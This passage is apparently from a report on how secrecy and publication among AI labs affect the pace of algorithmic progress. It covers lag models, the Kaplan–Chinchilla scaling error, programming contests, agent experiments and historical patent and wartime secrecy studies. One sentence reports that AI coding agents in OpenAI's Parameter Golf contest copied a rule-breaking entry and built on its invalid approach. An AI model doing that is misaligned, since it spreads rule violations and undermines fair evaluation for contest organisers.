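OpenAI also announced in September 2026 that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company began that effort after its researchers heard rumours of solutions to two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one. It then put about 10,000 AI agents to work, at a cost in the millions of dollars. A rumour like this can prompt labs to compete on a problem without revealing how to solve it, so two results that appear close together may have a common cause even if neither lab saw the other's work.

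Simultaneous discovery is evidence of wasted effort, but it also suggests that secrecy doesn't delay the field by much. If OpenAI had kept its refutation private, Anthropic's would still have come out a day later. Long delays are more likely for methods that only one developer finds.

### What a lag does to the rate of progress

Suppose the leading lab's algorithmic efficiency triples every year and every other lab copies its methods four months later. The followers always need about 1.44 times as much compute as the leader to get the same result, but their efficiency also triples every year. The lag keeps them behind without slowing their rate of improvement or the leader's.

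The result is different if developers build on each other's advances. Suppose Alder takes 12 months to produce an advance, Birch needs that advance to begin its own 12 months of work, and Alder then needs Birch's advance to begin its next. If both publish at once, the field gets an advance every 12 months. If each takes four months to learn what the other has done, the field gets one every 16 months, a 25% slower rate. After four years, the open field has made four advances and the secretive one three. If each advance triples efficiency, efficiency has improved 81-fold in the open field and 27-fold in the secretive one, and the gap keeps widening.

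If only half of the steps depend on a rival, the average step takes 14 months and the rate of progress is about 14% lower than it would be with no lag. If a step takes W months of work, the lag is L months and a share p of steps depend on rivals, the rate is W/(W + pL) of what it would be with no lag. The same lag therefore reduces the rate by a larger percentage when the work takes less time. If AI tools cut the work from 12 months to six and the lag stayed at four, the loss would rise from 25% to 40% when every step depends on a rival.

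These figures are probably too high, because Birch would work on something else in the meantime, which might be nearly as useful, or look for Alder's method itself. If it could find the method in two months, the lag would be two months, though Birch would have repeated experiments that Alder had already run.

Part of the lag would exist without secrecy. A developer that learns of a method may need three months to train a new model with it. If the developer can't begin the next step until training ends, each step takes 15 months with full publication and 16 with a month of secrecy, so the rate of progress falls by only about 6%. But researchers can often start improving a method in small experiments long before their company has used it in a finished model.

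It is harder to tell whether progress works like a chain, with each developer's steps depending on a rival's. Important advances have crossed company lines. OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's transformer, and several labs released reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, within months of OpenAI's o1. But developers also build on their own earlier work, and outsiders can't tell what share of steps depends on a rival. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant lag. Copying alone would produce such a lag, but mutual dependence could too, because the leader would slow down along with everyone else.

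### Errors and replication

Some repeated tests are useful because tests can go wrong, though so far every repeat has counted as waste. If 20 of the 1,000 ideas work, as before, and one in 20 of the useless ones looks like a success by chance, testing every idea once would turn up 20 real successes and 49 false ones. Only 29% of the apparent successes would be real. Testing those 69 again would leave about two false ones and raise the share of real successes to 89%. The second round is obviously worth doing, since it takes only 69 tests.

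The 328 accidental repeats in the secretive field don't provide this check, though. If Birch tests an idea that Alder has tested and gets a different answer, neither company finds out. Each has to repeat its own apparent successes. This reveals which ones were due to chance, but not mistakes in the company's methods, because those will probably produce the same wrong answer again.

OpenAI published a mistake of this kind in 2020. Jared Kaplan and his colleagues had studied how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Their scaling law had the best model size growing with compute to the power 0.88, which meant that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 7.6 times larger and train it on only 1.3 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected this in 2022, finding that the two should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2 times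 each for the same increase in compute.

In the meantime, developers built models too large for the amount of text they used. GPT-3 trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's own 2021 model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or barely one per parameter. After Chinchilla, the usual rule of thumb was about 20. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* quantifies the error as the compute used under Kaplan's advice divided by the compute needed to reach the same loss under Chinchilla's. This ratio, Chinchilla's compute multiplier, is two to four.

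Later researchers traced the disagreement largely to technical choices. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to how the two teams counted compute. Kaplan's team left out the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers, which the Chinchilla team included. In a small model that part is a large share of the total, so leaving it out can distort a trend that researchers then extend to much larger models.

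*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to reproducing Kaplan's result by copying much of the original set-up, including a parameter count that left out the final layer and a learning rate that rose gradually over the first 1.57 billion tokens of every run, a very long warm-up for a small model. OpenAI could have repeated its experiments many times with those settings and got the same answer, so finding the error took a team that did things differently.

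This episode is a fair objection to the idea that publication always speeds up the field. If OpenAI had kept its scaling law private, the bad advice would have misled only OpenAI, and some other lab might have found the better rule sooner. Published results can also draw researchers toward the same few ideas, whether or not those ideas are right.

But publication also limited the damage. Because OpenAI had published its scaling law, DeepMind could check it and publish a correction that let everyone stop following it. DeepMind has reportedly since adopted rules that might have delayed a paper as valuable as Chinchilla by at least six months. Rival labs would then have kept training oversized models until the paper came out or they ran the same experiments themselves.

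## Contests that compared open and closed disclosure

Nobody can rerun the years since 2020 with different publishing rules at the big AI companies, but programming contests are small enough to run under different rules, and their organisers can record every attempt, including failures. Competitors made faster progress when they could read each other's code, both in one randomised experiment and in a later comparison of contests with different rules.

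### A genomics contest under three rules

For *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015), Boudreau and Lakhani ran an experiment on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems for prizes. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem of writing an algorithm to identify the gene segments that make up a genetic sequence. An automatic system ran each submission on 100,000 sequences and scored its accuracy and speed. The 733 people who signed up were professional programmers and students in roughly equal numbers. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by their skill ratings on the site, then went down the list three people at a time, randomly assigning one to each of three groups, so the groups had about equal skill at the start.

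The contest lasted two weeks. In the open group, everyone could read a solution's full code as soon as someone submitted it. In the closed group, solutions stayed hidden until the end. The mixed group followed the closed rule for the first week and the open rule for the second. Members of the closed group could still see one another's scores and ranks, much as AI companies can see how their rivals' models do on public tests.

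| Outcome | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active participants (at least one submission) | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group got much better top results with much less work. Its active participants reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the closed group. Only about 60% gave their hours, but if they were typical, the open group worked about 330 hours in total and the closed group about 650.

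The benefit went to people near the top, since the open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's. Of the 33 open participants, 30 looked at other people's solutions, averaging 34 each. Many evidently couldn't turn what they read into a good solution of their own.

Only one group worked under each rule, which is a serious limitation. Scores within an open group aren't independent, because one person's good idea can raise everybody else's score. If an unusually inventive programmer had landed in the closed group by chance, that group's best score might have beaten the open group's. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring, because they fall between those of the other two on participation, submissions, approaches and best score, though not on the median. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from the open group's higher scores, but they think the trade-offs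 behind the scores apply elsewhere.

### Incentives and reuse

The main trade-off is that requiring early disclosure lets others build on work sooner but weakens the incentive to do it, because the reward is less certain. Boudreau and Lakhani argue that the reward is especially uncertain for unfinished work. A finished research article has named authors and can be cited, but it is hard to say how much credit a half-working piece of code deserves once ten people have used it in their own.

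In terms of the growth equation for ideas, the contest's open rule roughly halved research effort, S, but gave each participant a much larger stock of ideas, A_i, to draw on. For this problem, the larger stock more than made up for the lost effort, at least in the best scores.

Disclosure may not explain all of the lost effort, because the open group's best programmers also had less money to win. Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. In the closed group, the five highest scorers shared all of it, with $500 for first place. First place in the open group was worth only $250, because half of the money went to people whose code the winners said they had used. The legal scholar Chris Buccafusco raised this problem in his review of the experiment for JOTWELL, a website about new legal research. He added that the open rule gave weak programmers more reason to enter, since they could copy a strong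 solution near the end. A company that publishes a valuable method usually gives up some of what it could have earned from it, so it is reasonable to combine disclosure with a smaller prize. But the one-half split was arbitrary, and an AI company might lose much more or much less.

The experiment also varied when people disclosed their work, not whether they did. Before 2020, AI developers mostly published research after finishing it, which Boudreau and Lakhani would class with the closed rule. Their open rule was more like requiring every lab to post each experiment on the day it ran. But the closed group's contest ended before anyone could build on what its members revealed, while AI researchers had years to build on the transformer.

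The mixed rule is probably closest to the old publishing habits, because participants worked privately for a week and then saw everyone else's work. Almost as many people stayed active as under the closed rule, and the best score was 12 points higher. If that result held up in repeat trials, it would suggest that a delay preserves most of the incentive while still allowing a lot of reuse. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo would then do much less harm than its decisions not to publish at all. But the mixed group also saw every new submission immediately during the second week, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a delay.

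### Narrower search

Openness may also narrow the range of approaches people try. Three experts reviewed the contest's solutions, identified ten basic techniques and counted each distinct combination of them as an approach. The open group tried 19 approaches, while the closed group tried 27.

Some of that difference is expected because the open group made only 99 submissions, and any 99 of the closed group's 319 would probably miss a few of its approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani also used a better measure, the concentration of submissions. They squared each approach's share of the submissions and added up the squares, which gives 1 if everyone uses the same approach and a number near zero if the submissions are spread over very many. The open group scored 0.149 and the closed group 0.099, equivalent to about seven and ten equally popular approaches. A random 99 of the closed group's submissions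 would score about 0.105, so the smaller number of submissions explains little of the gap.

Whether this narrowing is harmful depends on the problem. Researchers often picture possible solutions as a landscape where each hill is an approach and height is the score. Refining a solution climbs one hill, but somebody has to start elsewhere to find out whether another is higher. In this contest the open group converged on good hills. All of its submissions used approaches whose best score in the whole experiment was above the median. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that on a more rugged landscape, openness could leave everyone stuck on a mediocre approach. A two-week contest is also poorly suited to detecting this harm, which appears only when the popular approach has stopped improving.

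*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) covers nearly 48,000 entries to 19 week-long contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Once the code was visible, entries became less varied as each contest went on, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the current leader. Among entries that took the lead, 94% were small changes ("tweaks") and 6% were big departures ("leaps"). But the average successful leap improved the score about ten times as much as the average successful tweak, so leaps provided roughly 40% of the improvement. If openness discourages leaps, that is a real drawback, though the contests can't show how many more leaps there would have been if the code had stayed hidden.

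OpenAI ran a more recent contest, Parameter Golf, in the spring of 2026. Competitors had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train the best language model they could fit into 16 megabytes, and they could read and build on one another's submissions. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, found that competitors converged on a common set of methods within a week, and that nearly everyone afterwards started from it. The most useful addition to an already strong entry was a technique that predicts text from counts of short sequences and is decades older than today's language models. It became prominent only in the last eight days, and just 5% of the strongest entries used it.

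The common starting point evidently left plenty of room for variety. The 429 strongest entries contained 222 different combinations of the twelve most common techniques, and only 6% of them shared the most popular combination. The crowd could still have overlooked a good idea because everyone was refining the same model, but this variety makes that less likely. Copying had another drawback. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that when an entry that broke the rules scored very well, competitors' AI coding agents sometimes copied it and built on its invalid approach.

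### Fresh starts and refinements

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, by Yian Yin and Dashun Wang, gives a mathematical reason why seeing the best solution should help so much. In its model, a solution has many components, each with its own score, and the total is a weighted sum of those scores. Someone making a new attempt can either draw a new random score for every component or start from the best known solution and redraw only one. When a component improves, the search moves on to the next.

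Attempts that start from scratch set records less and less often. If n attempts are random draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a record. The chance is 10% for the tenth attempt and 0.1% for the thousandth.

Refinements keep working for longer because, after each success, the search turns to a component that people have rarely tried to improve, and its current version is fairly easy to beat. The chance that the nth attempt sets a record then falls only about as fast as 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, 1/ln n halves, while 1/n shrinks by a factor of 100.

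People who can't see the best solution have to refine a worse one or beat it by starting from scratch. Yin and Wang predict that their chance of a record falls about as 1/n. The record holder can see its own solution, so secrecy doesn't make its attempts less productive. Suppose five developers make equal numbers of attempts. Under secrecy, only the leader's attempts, a fifth of the total, can refine the best solution, and in the model the field could lose up to 80% of its records. Real followers would do better, because they can work out much of what the leader did within months and then refine it.

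In data-science contests with hidden solutions, Yin and Wang found roughly the pattern they predicted. Record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate for long stretches, while everyone else's rate fell approximately as 1/n. But record holders are presumably also among the most skilled competitors, and would set more records than others even if nothing were hidden.

Experiments with AI agents avoid this problem because every competitor can be a copy of the same model. In *AgentGA* (2026), agents working on machine-learning tasks tried to beat the best existing solution. Those that inherited the files from earlier attempts succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 18% (8 of 45 tries) for those that started from nothing.

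### Contests that began closed

Yin and Wang returned to the MathWorks contests to compare open and closed rules directly. The first six contests were open from the start. In the other 13, held from 2004 onward, competitors couldn't see each other's code for the first two days. Over intervals of the same length, open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed ones.

This figure probably overstates how much secrecy hinders AI companies, because the closed days hid much more than code. According to Miu and colleagues, competitors didn't learn their own scores on the first day, and on the second they learned only how their entries ranked. It is hard to refine an entry without knowing whether a change has helped. AI companies, by contrast, can test their own models whenever they like and see their rivals' published results.

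The number of records is also a poor measure of progress. When the code is visible, anyone can take the lead with a trivial change, so an open phase could have 2.3 times as many records with far less than 2.3 times the improvement. And the contests provide little evidence about incentives, because the prizes were things like T-shirts. Competitors who mainly wanted recognition had little to lose by showing their code, since everyone could see who had written it.

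### AI agents as test subjects

The risk of being copied doesn't make AI agents work less hard, so experiments on agents can show the value of reuse without the loss of incentive. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) set up automated "laboratories" to find better ways of prompting a small language model to solve maths problems. Each laboratory wrote 40 papers. Three laboratories that could read each other's papers reached an average accuracy of 78.7%, while laboratories working alone averaged 77.4%. The model had started at 70.2%, so the isolated laboratories achieved about 85% of the gain made by those that shared papers.

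In the same experiment, a laboratory with no access to its own earlier papers stalled at about 74%. This result is more dramatic than the one for laboratories working alone, but it is less relevant to secrecy because a secretive company can still read its own files.

Sharing made a bigger difference in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026). On one task, a team of ten agents that posted their results to a forum scored 79.0 on average, against 69.1 for the best of ten agents working separately. Teams scored higher on 8 of the 12 tasks. Copying helped small teams but pulled large ones toward a single solution, the same narrowing that Boudreau and Lakhani saw in people.

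Agents can avoid some of this narrowing by dividing up the work. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared agents trying to make code run faster. Sharing what they had learned beat working separately in five of seven comparisons, but agents that shared and had specialised roles did best in all seven. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) makes a theoretical argument for the same policy, saying that an organisation should treat what information to pool and who works on what as separate decisions. Rival companies have no common manager to assign roles, but they have a commercial reason to differ from one another, which may limit how far they would converge if they all published.

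Secrecy doesn't guarantee variety either. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents worked on a model-training task with no contact, and five of them found the same first improvement within two experiments. About a third of their combined budget went to duplicates. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents improving a language model all chose the same main source of training data within an hour, and none tested it properly against another. Those agents could read each other's files, so copying may have contributed.

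### From contests to AI companies

Like Boudreau and Lakhani's closed group, AI companies can see rivals' scores but not their methods. Both can learn from a high score that something better is possible. The 29-point gap in best scores therefore reflects the added benefit of reading the code, which secretive AI companies give up. But that benefit is probably smaller for a company than for a TopCoder programmer, because contest code works as soon as you copy it, while a rival's training method may need retuning first.

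Attempts also cost far more in AI, where a large training run costs millions of dollars, than in the contest, where a programmer could submit dozens of solutions for free. At that price, it is very valuable to know what has worked for someone else, but it is also tempting to let someone else pay for the first test. One reader of the JOTWELL review expected that a $25 entry fee would have put off more programmers under the open rule, where they would be less sure of a large reward. Nobody has run that version, and AI companies may respond differently because they can profit from a method by selling products that use it.

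Contests are more realistic for research that can be done cheaply on small models. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, the record has fallen from 45 minutes to about 95 seconds, according to *Aster* (2026). The competition also helped produce Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI then used for its much larger model Kimi K2. Open refinement on small models can therefore sometimes produce methods that work on large ones.

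The main difference between contests and AI research is that a contest has a fixed problem. Everyone in a contest is trying to improve the same score, so any improvement is useful to all of them. A company that sells coding tools may gain little from a rival's method for generating video, so it matters less whether the rival discloses it or keeps it secret. Companies can also change what they are trying to improve. Miu and colleagues point out that this was impossible in the MathWorks contests, where entries could do the set task better but couldn't do anything new. Reasoning models, by contrast, gave developers a new way to use computing power. An idea like that may do badly on existing tests at first, and a crowd refining the current leader could easily pass over it. Contests are therefore better evidence about improvements to known methods, such as data filters and training settings, than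 about where new methods as important as the transformer will come from.

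## What secrecy did to later invention in other fields

Economists have studied what happened in older fields when researchers lost access to each other's work for years, which a two-week contest can't show. They used wars and changes in the law that suddenly altered who could read or use new knowledge. They mostly find that restrictions reduced later work on the affected ideas, by up to about a third. It is much harder to tell whether whole fields slowed down.

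### Patents that became public earlier or later

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public description of the invention. In the United States, that description used to appear only when the patent office granted the patent, often years after the inventor applied. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 generally required publication 18 months after filing, which was about a year and a half earlier than before. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) measured the effect of this earlier disclosure by comparing US patents with "twin" European patents that the Act didn't affect.

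After the change, later patents cited the US patents more often and sooner. Highly similar patents overlapped less, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues see both results as signs of less duplicated work, since an inventor who learns too late that a rival filed first may have to abandon the application after paying for the research. Patents in distant but related areas overlapped more, perhaps because inventors were picking up ideas from work less close to their own.

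The faster citations are weaker evidence than they look, because earlier publication allows earlier citation even if no inventor does anything differently. Inventors who have read a rival's application may also word their own claims to avoid it, which would reduce the overlap between patents without preventing any duplicate research. Licensing deals are stronger evidence because companies pay for them. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that the same law shortened the wait for such deals in the biomedical industry by about 10 months on average.

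During the Second World War, the US patent office kept many patent applications secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies this programme, which issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders on inventions such as radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography. An inventor who received an order could not disclose the invention or get a patent on it, and risked up to two years in prison for disobeying. The government lifted almost all the orders at once in November 1945.

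Gross compared long secrecy with short secrecy, because simply comparing secret patents with others would make secrecy look beneficial. Officials had picked out the more important inventions, which eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same age and type. A secrecy order on an application filed in 1940 or 1941 delayed the patent by about two and a half years, while an order on one filed in 1945 barely delayed it. For each filing year, Gross measured the gap between secret patents and others in the same technical class, and checked whether it changed as secrecy got shorter.

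Secrecy reduced follow-up work on patents by inventors who weren't contractors in the government's wartime research programme. Relative to ordinary patents from the same year, the chance of ever being cited was 13 percentage points higher for secret patents from 1945 than for those from 1940. That difference is substantial, given that about 86% of patents in this group received at least one citation. It came mainly from citations by patents filed three or four years after the secret one, then faded. Inventors apparently took up the secret ideas once they could read them, but some of the follow-up work that would have come earlier never happened.

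Gross found no detectable effect for government contractors, and none when he pooled all the patents. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, for example with military suppliers, which may have limited the damage. But they had a guaranteed customer and may have worked on different kinds of inventions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of limited sharing. Patents didn't list earlier patents until February 1947, so the citation record is incomplete. The missing citations probably hide some of the harm, since inventors could build on ordinary patents during the war but not on secret ones.

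### Access to the best research

The First World War cut scientists off from foreign research more thoroughly. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but by 1917 it took around 500. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its wartime allies until 1926.

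Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to the share going to research from home. Scientists kept citing the enemy's prewar research, so they had probably not seen the newer work. If they had been refusing to credit the enemy, they would have stopped citing the older papers too.

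Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by following 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, comparing fields that had relied on the enemy's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. Before the war, about 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the enemy side, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year in top journals, relative to the biologists. Italian physicists were among the most dependent on enemy research, and their estimated loss was 55% relative to a field that had used only leading research from home.

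Losing access to the top 1% of papers, ranked by later citations, reduced output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. Fields like American biochemistry also produced fewer papers that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. The estimated fall was about as large as a scientist's entire prewar chance of writing such a paper, which was roughly one in a thousand per year. Scientists compete for a limited number of nominations, so some of those the biochemists lost may have gone to other people. The number of new scientific terms isn't limited in this way, and the affected scientists introduced fewer of those too, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

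The war also disrupted science in other ways that might explain the result. Students went off to fight, and prominent chemists worked on poison gas. But the result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists and when they accounted for each country's deaths. It also appeared among American scientists alone, who worked far from the fighting, though that finding was only borderline significant.

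Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on the enemy, though that estimate could be due to chance. In the main comparison, the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.136). Some of the loss may therefore have come from depending on any foreign research in wartime. Friendly research also arrived more slowly. The British journal *Nature* took nearly three times as long to reach Harvard, but the delay was only a few weeks. So we can't tell from the study how much harm a delay of a given length does.

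The slow recovery is also puzzling. The German chemistry journal was arriving only about 100 days late by 1921 and almost as fast as before the war by 1927, yet the affected scientists had still not regained their relative output by 1930. One reason may be that German scientists couldn't attend most international conferences in the early 1920s, and reading a paper may be less useful than talking to its author. Some scientists may also have moved to different problems and stayed with them.

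Judging by their paper titles, scientists in the two camps started working on more different topics after 1914, much as secrecy widened the search in the genomics contest. The extra variety evidently didn't make up for the lost access, at least for the scientists who had depended most on that access.

### Knowledge that people could see but not freely use

A company can publish its knowledge and still restrict what others do with it. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and put every gene it sequenced into the public domain. Celera, a private firm, ran its own sequencing effort from 1999 to 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it freely, but companies had to pay substantial fees and negotiate a licence for any product they developed from it. These terms applied to a gene only until the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced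 all of Celera's genes.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera held, about 6% of all known human genes, with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, Celera's genes had led to an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, and the others to 2.1. About 3% of Celera's genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

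Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with, so Williams also looked at whether research on a gene increased once the restriction ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer attracted less research. The second comparison is valid only if the public project didn't get to the most valuable genes first, and she found no sign that it had. Across her tests, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The loss persisted after the genes became free to use, even though Celera had held them for at most two years.

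Williams cites similar evidence on genetically engineered mice. After the chemical company DuPont's restrictions on certain mice ended, citations to papers about those mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to papers about other mice. The same research suggests that the restrictions had reduced the variety of experiments, whereas in the contests openness narrowed the search. Restrictions can apparently reduce variety when people can't experiment without the restricted thing.

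Cornish steam engines provide an older example. James Watt patented a much more efficient engine in 1769, and his patent lasted until 1800, according to P2P Foundation's *Collective Invention of Steam Engines*. Cornish mine owners, who needed engines to pump water out of their mines, resented that he would not license the design cheaply, and some used illegal copies. After the patent expired, few Cornish engineers filed patents of their own. From 1811 a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, listed each engine's design details and how much water it raised for a given amount of coal.

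*Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2004) presents the Cornish mining district as a case of "collective invention", the economist Robert Allen's term for settings where competing firms share technical knowledge. Nuvolari argues that such settings were a crucial source of innovation early in industrialisation, and that economic historians had neglected them because they focused on patents. In *Data for engineering design*, he links the *Reporter* to the development of engines that used high-pressure steam and let it expand to do more work.

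The average engine performance in the *Reporter* more than doubled between the mid-1810s and 1840. This measure is unusually close to algorithmic progress, with coal in place of compute. But without a comparison group, nobody knows how fast the engines would have improved if their builders had kept their work secret. Mine owners also had a strong reason to save fuel anyway, because Cornwall had to import its coal.

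Cornish mine owners also had less to lose by sharing than AI companies do. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when any engine in the district improved. An engineer whose engine did well in the *Reporter* could expect more work.

### Effects on investment

Disclosure could still slow a field by making research less profitable. Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, explains that the 1999 law could have slowed or sped up innovation, because earlier publication shortens a firm's lead over its competitors but also lets the firm learn from them.

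Hegde and colleagues found that research spending rose more after the law at firms whose patents normally took longer to be granted, which were the firms the law affected most. For each standard deviation of extra delay (a standard measure of how much firms differ), a firm's spending rose by 4% more. This compares firms with each other, so it doesn't give the change in total spending, but it is the opposite of what you would expect if early disclosure discouraged research. An earlier draft, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, contains a model in which disclosure leads to more patents but makes the average one a smaller and less original step.

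The secrecy orders discouraged investment. Gross compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications in a given technology that were placed under secrecy orders. Firms with orders on all of their applications were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that technology in 1946–1950 than firms with orders on almost none. The effect was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. It was concentrated among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some firms may have continued the research without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

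These firms couldn't discuss their inventions, had no patents on them, and often couldn't sell the products. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 45 new chemical terms from the titles of secret patents, and found none in the 1944 edition and one in the 1946 edition. About a tenth of the new terms from other patents appeared in those editions. An AI company can use a secret training method in its products immediately, so its secrecy probably encourages research, whereas the wartime orders discouraged it.

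Celera is the best example of exclusivity speeding up a field. The public project had planned to finish in 2005, but after Celera launched in 1998, the project moved the date forward to 2003 and promised an earlier draft. Many observers credited Celera. If every gene would otherwise have attracted the same amount of later research, a 25% loss on 6% of genes is only 1.5% of the total. Getting the whole genome two years sooner could easily have been worth more than that. Williams doesn't try to settle whether Celera's entry was good overall, but she suggests that paying the firm a lump sum might have provided the incentive without the restrictions.

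### Delays, lasting blocks and whole fields

Most of these cases involve a delay, and none shows what happens when useful knowledge never comes out.

| Study | What changed | Duration | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegde and colleagues | Earlier publication of US patent applications | About 1.5 years sooner | Follow-on patents | More and faster citations, less overlap between very similar patents |
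| Gross | Secrecy orders | Up to about five years | Follow-on patents | 13 points between long and short secrecy; no detectable effect for contractors |
| Iaria and colleagues | Delayed journals, cancelled meetings and a boycott | 1914 to 1926 | Scientists' output, including leading work | About 33% fewer papers by US biochemists, relative to biologists |
| Williams | Licences required for commercial use | Up to two years | Follow-on research and products | 20% to 30% less |
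| Nuvolari | Shared engine designs and performance figures | Decades from 1811 | Performance of the engines | Large improvement, with no comparison group |

Watt's patent blocked others from using his design for three decades, but the design itself was known. Gross's citation estimates can't include wartime applications that were abandoned or kept secret and so never became patents. These studies therefore provide very little evidence about knowledge that may stay private for good, such as AI companies' failed experiments.

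The three studies with the cleanest comparisons, by Hegde and colleagues, by Gross, and by Williams, measure how much people built on particular inventions. That matters for progress, but it differs from how fast the best technology improved. Iaria and colleagues get closer to the frontier by looking at leading scientists and Nobel-nominated papers. The Cornish figures measure the technology itself, but they are the weakest evidence about cause.

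Follow-on studies can also exaggerate the loss to a field, because people who avoid a restricted idea usually work on something else. Suppose 100 scientists are split evenly between restricted and open genes, and ten of them move to the open ones. The restricted genes now have 40 scientists and the open ones 60, so a comparison would show a third less research on the restricted genes, although the total hasn't changed. The field has still lost something if the restricted genes were the better ones to study, but probably much less than a third of its output.

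Gross found no clear effect on whole technologies. The patent classes with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before the war and continued to do so afterwards, apart from a dip in 1946–1948 that may have come from the end of wartime research. They could have grown even faster without the orders, but there is no good comparison group to check. The effect of secrecy in AI is similarly hard to measure, because spending has grown along with secrecy.

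### What carries over to AI

Written methods, such as a data filter or a scaling law, are AI's closest parallel to patents. CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation* gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried two thousand filament materials before finding one that worked in his light bulb. His patent revealed his method to everyone else. If AI companies published their methods sooner, they would probably repeat less of each other's work, as US inventors seem to have done after 1999.

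The delays in these studies are long by AI standards. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer whose methods are 18 months old needs about 5.2 times as much compute as the leader for the same result. It would need almost 16 times as much after two and a half years, the delay under the early secrecy orders, but only about 1.7 times as much after six months, the reported length of DeepMind's embargo. These figures assume that the developer discovers nothing itself and hears nothing from anyone else, so the real gaps would be smaller. A patent system that publishes after 18 months would still spread AI methods slowly.

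The need for compute further weakens the parallel with AI. An American biochemist who received a German journal could usually try its methods in an ordinary laboratory, but a small AI developer often can't afford to test a method at scale, so disclosure would mainly help a few rich rivals. Iaria and colleagues found a similar pattern among scientists, with the more productive ones losing the most papers. Annual output fell by 5 to 15 times as many papers for scientists with above-average output before the war as for the rest, although the less productive scientists lost a larger share of their output.

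The wartime isolation was also much more complete than any AI companies can impose. A German chemist couldn't take a job at Harvard in 1917, whereas AI researchers regularly move between rival companies and take their practical skills with them. A 33% loss is therefore probably too high an estimate for developers that can still hire from each other. It may be more realistic for researchers outside the leading companies, who have fewer ways to learn what those companies know.

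The investment results apply least well to AI. US firms that had to publish sooner could still get a patent, which would stop rivals from copying the invention. AI companies often have no such protection for a training method, and they would struggle to detect a rival using it inside a private data centre. The 4% rise in research spending is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would invest as much if they had to publish. Celera's terms are a better parallel for an open-weight model with a restrictive licence, which people can examine but can't freely build into a product.

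A rough estimate for AI depends on a guess about how much of the field's research is affected by secrecy. Suppose half of all promising research builds on methods that some company keeps private, and secrecy reduces that half by 25%, the middle of Williams's range. If the affected researchers did nothing else useful, the field would lose about 12% of its research output. If they switched to projects half as valuable, it would lose about 6%. Either loss would be hard to see in a field where efficiency may be tripling every year.

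## Concentration of researchers and compute

A loss that large is plausible only if the researchers who can't see the private methods would have done a lot with them. There is a serious argument that they wouldn't have. Testing an idea properly can take large experiments, which only a few companies can afford, and some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones. The best-paid researchers work at those companies. Companies also fund research because they expect to profit from keeping the results private, so they might discover less if they had to publish. Epoch AI makes most of these points in its essay on whether developers with little compute can keep up with the leaders, although the essay doesn't address how much secrecy slows the field.

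### Compute as the limit on experiments

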